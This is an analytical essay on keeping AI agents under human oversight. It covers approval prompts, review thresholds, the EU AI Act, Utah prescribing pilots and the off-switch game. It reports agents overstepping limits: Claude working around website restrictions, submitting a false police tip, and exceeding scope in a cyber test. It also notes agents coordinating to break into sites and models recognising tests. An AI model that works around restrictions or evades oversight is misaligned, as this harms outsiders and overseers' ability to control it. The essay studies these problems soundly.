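The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Mackworth found a similar decline in people watching a clock.

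The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second safeguard. They stopped six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 5%, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The commands that the check missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

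A company ran this study on its own product and published it to explain a new default setting. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they were probably less careful than a programmer with a real database. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether some people are reliably good at this. Sampling error alone would put the testers' true rate between about 12% and 16%, but different commands or people could give a very different result.

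The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands its check blocks. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, saw at least one block in about 10% of sessions, which suggests that false alarms are not extremely common.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated screening. However, users chose their own setting, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

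### Where a person should still look

In auto mode, the software checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. For example, before code is sent somewhere, it checks whether the destination is public. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and the software flagged the mismatch when Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

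After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user, who did worse than the check in the test, then has to review the hardest sessions. But a prompt that appears only after repeated blocks also warns the user, who may read it more carefully than one in a long series of routine requests.

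Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on), even though people missed most of the dangerous commands in a test. An unreliable reviewer can still be worthwhile when the stakes are high enough, and a person who reviews three important changes a day can spend more time on each than one who reviews 300 commands.

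In the earlier web page example, it would be sensible for the programmer to approve the plan, let the software screen the edits and tests, and require the agent to get approval before deleting the table. The approval request should show when anyone last used the table and whether a backup exists, because without that information the programmer would be guessing whether the deletion is safe.

### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act asks

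Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it with a button or similar procedure. The safeguards must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy, and the context.

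Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, it requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Whether Article 14 covers an agent depends mostly on what the agent is for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) classifies agents that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. For an ordinary coding agent, it lists only the Act's transparency duties. The Act classifies systems by their purpose rather than by the stakes of each action, so a coding agent could delete a company's customer database without Article 14 applying to it.

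Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would start to apply to uses such as recruitment on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The new date would be December 2, 2027 at the latest for those uses, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On the proposed timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind a company whose agent ranks applicants.

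The standards meant to turn the article into specific engineering requirements are also late. In April, Nannini and colleagues reported that the standard on human oversight was still a working draft. Until it is final, developers have to decide what effective oversight means for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

### The Singapore Consensus on relaxing approval

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) address such agents more directly in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It came out of a May meeting of AI companies, government institutes, academics and campaign groups, and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

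Because people can't approve every action in a long chain, the principle on human oversight recommends that they make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Users can relax these approvals as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that its autonomy "is earned rather than granted by default". Developers should base the change on the agent's performance data instead of fixing the level of autonomy in advance.

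Bengio and colleagues also describe rules and products that already work partly this way. Singapore's framework for agents lists four reasons to require approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behavior, and limits set by the user. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

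The consensus is useful because it makes reliability a condition for less review, whereas many users just stop reading the prompts. But it sets no threshold for reliability, so two companies could both claim to follow it even if one relaxed its checks after 20 successful actions and the other after 20,000.

### How much evidence it takes to review less

A simple calculation gives a starting point. If an agent's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

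(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 cases without an error, the upper limit is about 3%, and after 500 it is about 0.6%. The true rate may be much lower, but the record is still too short to show it. Lonkar's figure of 2,995 error-free tests for an error rate below one in a thousand comes from the same calculation.

A few errors don't make the record useless, but they do raise the limit.

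| Cases reviewed | Upper limit with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on the stakes. A check stops paying when p·d·L falls below c. Putting the cautious estimate 3/n in place of p gives the number of clean cases needed before dropping the check:

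n ≥ 3·d·L/c.

Suppose a check costs $5 and catches 90% of errors. If an error costs $200, the reviewer can stop checking after 108 error-free cases. At $1,000 per error, the reviewer needs 540 error-free cases, and at $100,000, 54,000. The number needed grows in proportion to the loss, so a record long enough to justify less review of routine work may be far too short for dangerous work.

By the same calculation, an experienced Claude Code user who has completed 750 sessions without a serious accident can put the upper limit on the risk of one at about 0.4% per session, or one accident in 250 sessions. That may be fine for a personal project the user can restore from a backup. But at that rate, a user who runs ten sessions a day on a company's live database could face an accident every five weeks of work. The 750 sessions provide even less reassurance if few of them involved a live database.

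### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has built this kind of gradual reduction in review into its trials of AI in medicine. In October 2026, a system from Nolla Health began issuing first prescriptions for acne to adults without an office visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the middle stage as covering 500 patients, so sampling may begin only after the 600th patient.

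If the first 100 prescriptions contained no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. Up to 12 of the next 400 patients might then get a wrong prescription before a physician reviewed it. This seems tolerable for acne creams, because a physician reviews the prescriptions daily at this stage and can tell a patient to stop using one. The system can't prescribe pills and doesn't treat severe acne.

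Dropping full review after 500 patients is a bigger step, because nobody would look at most prescriptions any more. If review had found no errors by then, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 0.6%, or six wrong prescriptions per 1,000 patients. With the invented figures of $5 per check and a 90% catch rate, that record would justify dropping the check if an error costs up to about $926. A mistake with a skin cream will usually cost less than that, but one with a heart drug could cost far more.

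The pilot does allow some disagreement between physicians and the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that two physicians must approve each prescription at first, and that a company can apply for lighter review once physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time. The office describes the later stages as weekly reviews and then monthly samples of at least 10%, which differs from the press accounts.

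Five disagreements in 100 cases could occur even if the true disagreement rate were about 10%. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would meet the 95% threshold in about 79% of 100-case trials, but one with a rate of 92% would still meet it in about 18%.

A disagreement isn't always an error, since physicians also disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports early results from a separate pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. Physicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another, and the system mostly erred on the side of caution. Requiring perfect agreement would therefore make little sense. It would be better to have physicians identify the harmful disagreements and apply the 3/n rule to those.

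Utah does set a limit of zero for one kind of error. The system must never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy or severe acne that should send the patient to a person. But only patients with such a condition can test whether the system catches them. If ten of the first 100 patients have one and the system stops all ten, it could still miss up to about 26% of such patients in future. Testing it on several hundred invented patients with these conditions would give better evidence without putting anyone at risk.

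Utah demands more evidence in its psychiatric refill pilot, run by Legion Health. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement over 250 cases that a physician reviews beforehand, then more than 99% over 1,000 cases reviewed afterwards. Legion's system can only renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written, which is a narrower task than Nolla's, but an error in psychiatric treatment could be much more serious than a rash. The stricter thresholds fit the office's principle that the evidence it requires "rises with the risk".

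In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's refill pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every refill. That was a good reason to let the first stage continue, but it doesn't support moving to the next one. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* cites an analysis in the medical journal JAMA Health Forum that found limited evidence from before the Doctronic pilot and called for independent evaluation and public results.

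### Why a clean record can mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share d of them and have detected none, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/(n·d).

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Limit after 100 cases | Limit after 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 6% | 1.2% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 22% | 4.4% |

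Physicians checking a prescription are probably much better at catching errors than testers clicking through prompts, but without a test nobody knows by how much. Utah's use of two physicians should help. If each caught 70% of errors independently, together they would catch 91%. They would do worse if both saw the AI's recommendation first and found the same wrong answer convincing. The state could reduce this problem by having physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, and it could measure their catch rate by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones.

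The rule also depends on future cases resembling past ones. Doctronic's system renews nearly 200 medications, and Utah originally allowed it to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, so some drugs might have appeared once or never. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medications before that group advances. With no errors, that puts the limit near 1.2% for each group, although a group could still advance with very few prescriptions for its rarer drugs. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

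Repeated cases from one source also count for less, as with Lonkar's invoices from a single supplier, five refills for the same patient, or 50 edits by a coding agent to the same simple program. Later patients may also differ from the first 100, for example by having other skin conditions or taking worse photographs.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence too. A system with a true error rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 cases without an error. If its developer could start again after every failure, it would have about a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The state should count failed attempts, and should be equally careful when it tests many systems. Its presentation mentions about 40 new proposals. If all 40 systems had a 3% error rate, about two would probably pass by luck.

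An update can make an agent's review record obsolete, because the reviewed cases came from the old version. An agent can also change without an update. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent that stores information from earlier sessions may stop behaving as it did when someone approved it, and they recommend monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports.

After an update, a developer may not have to collect all the evidence again. It can run the old cases through the new version and have people review every answer that changed. This takes little work and can find new errors in familiar cases, but it doesn't test how the new version handles unfamiliar ones.

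Sampling may be too slow to catch such a change. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 2% in a system that issues 500 prescriptions a month, giving about ten patients a month the wrong one. If reviewers check a 10% sample, or 50 prescriptions, and catch 70% of the errors they see, they have about a 51% chance of finding even one that month. Utah restores full review after a critical failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event, but the office's public list of triggers doesn't include an ordinary update. If physicians instead reviewed the first 100 prescriptions after each update, they would have about a 76% chance of finding an error and could correct it before the patient received the medicine.

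## Whether these methods would keep advanced AI under control

The methods that work on rovers, factory robots and driverless taxis should also work on advanced AI wherever people can confine it, stop it safely and check its output. They are weakest against an AI agent that can take many kinds of action and gets around a restriction when it should stop. Supervising physical machines relies on five conditions, and current AI only partly meets each one.

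| Condition | A machine that meets it | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is safe | A robot arm that brakes and stays still | The stop itself causes harm |
| The task is bounded | A rover inside its keep-in zones | Designers can't foresee what to guard against |
| The operator can judge the result | A welding robot whose welds an inspector can test | Approval means little |
| Failures are mostly independent | Two sensors that wear out at different times | A machine and its backup fail together |
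| The machine doesn't work against its supervisor | A press with a worn brake | The machine may find the gap in a safeguard |

### Stopping an agent partway through a job

Software is in some ways easier to stop than a robot. A software agent has no momentum, so it can't swing off its path as a robot arm can in an emergency stop. A computer can also save its work and resume hours later. If a coding agent is editing a private copy of a program, switching it off halfway wastes a few minutes and harms nobody.

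Stopping an agent is riskier once other people depend on its work. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts to a new billing system and deletes each old record after copying it. If someone stops it after 6,000 accounts, neither system has a complete list, so the company can't bill everyone from either one. Database engineers prevent this by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. But this can't undo any emails the agent has already sent customers about the move.

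A stop also has to reach everything the agent has started. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that an agent can recruit other AI systems as assistants, start transactions and make payments. A factory robot's power switch stops every motor in the arm, but switching off one agent may leave its assistants running on another company's computers. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the assistants permissions that expire unless the first agent keeps renewing them. As with a robot's hold-to-run control, the work then stops by default.

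Developers can often make it safe to stop a system, but for each task they have to decide beforehand where the work can pause without harm.

### Keeping the task within limits

An engineer who installs a welding robot knows how far the arm can reach and what it will weld. With an agent, the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, so the user can know the job without knowing what the agent will do. Reed and colleagues call the freedom to set the goal "goal autonomy" and the freedom to choose the means "solution autonomy".

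Even a small job can be open-ended. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) begins with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude had to choose the stock, set prices and make a profit. It found drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. It once proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

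A later version, with better tools and a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The job was the same but the customers were different, so good results in one office were a poor predictor of results in the other.

A limit that exists only in the instructions is weak. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. With so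 few runs, the true rate for this test could be from about 11% to 35%. The model was told to break into a network, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary office work.

The best argument that people can limit an agent's task is that they can build the limits outside the model. An agent on a computer with no network connection can't reach a real company's website, however it interprets its instructions. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. In the vending machine experiment, a payment system that blocked any sale below cost would have prevented the losses on metal cubes without any change to Claude.

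Tight limits make an agent less useful, though. An agent that books travel needs access to websites and a payment card, and nobody can list everything it could do with them. Companies sell agents largely because agents can take on varied work, so these companies have a strong incentive to loosen the limits.

### Accepting work that nobody could have produced

A person can judge work that they couldn't do themselves. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on so much computer calculation that, after years of work, the referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof in a formal language, and in 2014 computers finished checking every step.

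Lean, a widely used program for checking proofs, works on the same principle. A small core program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The test is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, and whether or not the author meant to mislead. AI models have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. When a proof passes this check, people can accept it even if they could not have found it themselves.

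People still have to confirm that the theorem means what they intended. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists, and it writes the requirement as "each item in the output is at least as large as the one before". A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The company has to add one more line requiring that the output contain the same items as the input. But nobody knows how to write down everything that matters for a program that manages a hospital ward.

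Most work that people give to AI has weaker checks than a formal proof.

| Result | Available check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | A proof checker | A wrongly stated theorem |
| A change to a program | Automated tests | Situations that nobody tested |
| A new material | A laboratory experiment | Harm that appears years later |
| A summary of 500 documents | Comparing a sample with the originals | An important point that the summary leaves out |
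| A ten-year business strategy | Expert opinion | A mistake that the experts would also make |

People can't dependably check the strategy before the results come in, and a bad strategy may look good for nine years. The same is true of much policy advice and of plans for making future AI safe. Asking the model to explain itself helps only partly because, as Reed and colleagues warn, an AI model can give a plausible but false account of its reasoning. Dividing the job into pieces that people can check separately works better, although they may still miss an error in how the pieces fit together.

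### Failures shared by many copies

Backups protect people because two parts rarely fail at once. If two sensors each miss a person once in 100 times, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss once in 10,000 times. If the sensors share a blind spot, the second one doesn't help detect a person there.

Copies of an AI model have far more in common than two sensors do. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious error on any day. If the errors are independent, the company can expect about one a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million. If instead the errors all come from one shared flaw that appears on one day in a thousand, the average is still one error a day, but the company typically sees none for years and then 1,000 at once. That would overwhelm a support team that can handle a few errors a day, as the San Francisco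 blackout overwhelmed Waymo's.

Copies of a model don't always fail together. In the UK test, the same model exceeded its scope in nine of 43 runs. A company can also release an update to 1% of its users first, or have another developer's model check the work. These measures help more with flaws that show up quickly than with rare flaws or flaws that both models share because of similar training data.

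Agents can also act together. In each of the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, a single copy of Claude acted without trying to coordinate with other agents. But the Ukrainian article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Sizov, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents have worked together to break into websites in search of information. Calculating the risk from each agent separately would underestimate the danger from such a group.

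### Agents that worked around restrictions

A safeguard gives less protection against a machine that searches for a way past it than against one that fails at random, such as a press with a worn brake. If a barrier has one weak point among 10,000 places, a machine that bumps into it at random 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of getting through, while a machine that tries each place in turn is certain to get through eventually. Engineers who calculate only the chance of a random failure will therefore overestimate how well the barrier works against a machine that searches.

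Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes behavior of this kind on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. For example, Claude obtained data that a restriction should have kept from it, and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal impact, and considers them much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

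Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of the behavior as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. A safe state protects people only if the machine enters it, and in these cases Claude did not stop.

In one case on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, as instructed, when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site's records list the tip as spam, and it never reached the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them 81 days later. Anthropic hadn't noticed the tip in time to withdraw it, and the harm stayed small because the site treated it as spam.

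Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents, as Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) also reports. Sizov adds that the company found the new cases in a review that began in July, and that it does not yet consider its alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as people intend, sufficient for web searches and computer use.

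Cutting the connection is a sensible precaution because it doesn't depend on Claude's cooperation, but it also means Anthropic can't fully test how an agent behaves on real websites. Anthropic could build realistic copies, but these will probably lack some of the oddities that cause agents to make mistakes. The suspension covers internal evaluations, so it doesn't limit the agents that customers use.

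It is debatable whether this counts as working against a supervisor. Anthropic points out in its September assessment that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to hide the evidence. A supervisor who read the records could therefore find out what had happened. Reviews and error counts still work in such a case, which is an advantage over a machine that conceals its mistakes.

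But the same assessment weakens the explanation that the model thought it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. The company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack. That may be right, but an agent can defeat a safeguard without being hostile. Some models can also now tell when they are being tested, which makes good behavior in a test less reassuring.

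### The off-switch game

A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to show when a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone. A robot considering an act has three choices. It can act immediately without consulting the person, propose the act and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth zero.

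The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure whether the act would help. Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average. A perfect judge would allow the act when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, because the person's decision tells it something it didn't know.

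Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. The value of deferring becomes

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time is worth 5, and deferring to someone who errs 30% of the time is worth 3. At a 40% error rate, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting. Above 40%, the robot does better by ignoring the person; deferring to a coin toss, for example, would be worth only 1.

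When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that would otherwise act should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. The table shows how this rule changes with the robot's confidence and the stakes.

| Chance that the act is good | Gain if good | Loss if bad | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring pays if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
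| 60% | 10 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99.5% | 10 | 10 | 9.90 | 9.95 | 0.5% |
| 99.5% | 10 | 1,000 | 4.95 | 9.95 | 33% |

As the robot becomes more confident, it has less reason to defer, even to a good judge, but higher stakes give it more reason to. In the last row, the robot is almost certain that the act is good, but an error would be so harmful that it is still worth waiting for the judgment of a person who is wrong a quarter of the time. This supports the usual practice of keeping more human control where errors are worse, provided that the robot correctly estimates how bad an error would be.

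Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version. Deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain what the person wants has a reason to defer only if the person never makes a mistake. For deferring to help, the person's choice must also depend on whether the act is good. If the switch worked at random, deferring would never be better than the best alternative.

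They don't conclude that a machine should always defer. A driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch, because the car's job is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

### Objections to the game's assumptions

The most serious objection is that the game assumes much of what developers need to achieve. Its robot already has the goal of benefiting the person, is suitably unsure what that requires, and treats the person's decisions as evidence. Nobody has shown that current AI agents work this way. The robot in the game would take a restriction on a website as a sign that someone might not want it to proceed, whereas Claude treated restrictions as obstacles in the October cases.

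The robot may also consider the wrong set of possible objectives. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that a programmer's error in describing what people might want can remove the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. If the true objective isn't among the possibilities the robot considers, it can become confident in a false one, conclude that the person is mistaken, and ignore the command when people most need it to obey.

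Even without such an error, a robot that learns from people gradually becomes less uncertain. Once it has learned everything it can from their decisions, it gains nothing by asking. This would be harmless if the robot had learned correctly, but people may have no independent way to tell whether it has.

Another assumption is that people are less likely to make mistakes when the stakes are higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this into their formula for an imperfect judge. With one setting, a person is wrong 40% of the time when 10 is at stake, but less than 2% of the time when 100 is. Real supervisors aren't so dependable. Uber's operator looked away from the road even though lives were at stake, and the Patriot crews made fatal mistakes under time pressure.

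*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes this restriction by allowing any pattern of beliefs and human errors. It describes the original assumptions as typically unrealistic and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. The more general result makes the game easier to apply, but applying it still requires measuring how often real people make mistakes.

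A single error rate also doesn't distinguish between missing bad acts and blocking good ones. Deferring to a reviewer who stops only 13.6% of bad acts, like the testers in Anthropic's study, and wrongly blocks 3% of good ones would still produce a gain of about 0.36 in the first row of the table. In the second row, where the act is good 90% of the time, deferring would produce a loss of about 0.13. The small gain in the first row would disappear if waiting for an answer caused a loss of more than 0.36.

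The basic game also gives the person enough information to judge the act. In practice, an agent may have read thousands of files, while the reviewer sees a three-line request. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies such cases and finds that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person may do best to avoid shutdown. For example, a robot might know that a pump is about to burst, while the person sees only a request to shut down a pump that seems to be working. If the robot can't explain the danger in time, deferring to the person may lead to a worse result. But a machine with a mistaken belief about the pump would reason the same way, so designers can't safely let every machine decide when the person knows too little.

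### Disagreement about whether people can stay in control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect established safety practice to extend to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people can control AI without perfecting a model's goals or approving everything it does, using methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic shutoffs, limited access rights and formal verification. They also expect organizations to adopt AI gradually in dangerous work, because a system would first have to perform well in less important settings. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of many people's jobs.

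They point to driverless cars as evidence that safety can be good for business. Waymo is still carrying passengers, while Uber and Cruise gave up their driverless taxi programs after serious accidents. The argument is good when it concerns accidents that a company and its regulators can survive and learn from. It is less reassuring about irreversible harm, since the lesson from Uber's program came after Elaine Herzberg's death. Gradual adoption also protects people only if the early tests are contained. In the UK test, an agent affected outsiders while it was still being tested.

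Mary Cummings, who co-wrote the study of drone operators' waiting times and later advised the US auto safety regulator, draws less comforting lessons from the same industry. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), she argues that automation replaces drivers' errors with errors by the people who write the software. She also warns that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict, needs constant maintenance as the world changes, and can disrupt the larger systems around it. One of her examples is driverless cars that stop in traffic and block emergency vehicles.

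Cummings' argument is compatible with keeping AI under control, but it implies that developers need to test AI where it will be used, keep testing it, and employ people who know how it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that. Their practical disagreement with her is about how much of this work companies will do without pressure from regulators, and the record of driverless cars supports her caution.

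Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks full control of a more capable system is impossible. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates what control could mean with the example of a passenger who tells a driverless car, "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
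| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Decides without any order to stop at a gym, because the passenger needs exercise |

Under explicit control, the person is in charge but may give a disastrous order. Each later arrangement relies more on the car's judgment, and under delegated control the passenger no longer decides anything. Yampolskiy argues that no arrangement gives people both full control and full safety. The problem gets harder as systems become more capable, because people can't reliably predict their decisions or understand their reasons. He therefore wants developers to prove that their systems are controllable before building them.

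The car example illustrates the trade-off convincingly, but it doesn't show that the trade-off is unmanageable. People already accept implicit control from elevators and driverless taxis, which won't stop where stopping would be dangerous. Yampolskiy also relies on general limits from computer science, such as the proof that no procedure can predict the behavior of every possible program. People can still verify a particular program designed to be verified, as proof checkers show. But today's large AI models aren't designed that way, and nobody can yet verify their behavior as a whole. His argument is therefore stronger against a promise of complete control than against the claim that people can limit certain harms.

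Legal scholars raise a more immediate problem, which is that many rules assume somebody already has control. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act assumes people can define a system when they release it, that its risks are fairly stable, and that responsibilities are clearly divided. Agents strain all these assumptions. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's oversight requirements a poor fit for systems intended to work largely without people, and think regulators who check only occasionally lack the means to intervene in an agent's actions.

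Reed and colleagues add that the law usually holds people responsible for what they control. With an agent, the developer may know the model's weaknesses but not how a bank will use it, and the bank doesn't know those weaknesses. They think that reviewing an agent's conduct afterwards becomes an ineffective way to manage risk, and they want regulators to take a more active role and to cover the companies that supply the AI. The stop button that Article 14 of the AI Act requires also helps only if the person who can press it learns of the problem in time.

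Rolling back an agent's actions can't recall a message that people have already read, and asking for approval after a payment has gone through is too late. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examines which safeguards are visible in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37, points at which someone could stop it in six, ways to recover from a mistake in two, and a way for an affected person to challenge an action in one. The sample favored detailed documents, and the study measured what they disclose, so some systems may have safeguards that the documents don't mention. Still, a buyer who relied on these documents would often learn how to watch an agent but not how to stop it or repair the damage.

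European lawmakers have some time to address these problems, though companies are already using agents. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's Council gave final approval in June 2026 to delaying the rules for high-risk systems.
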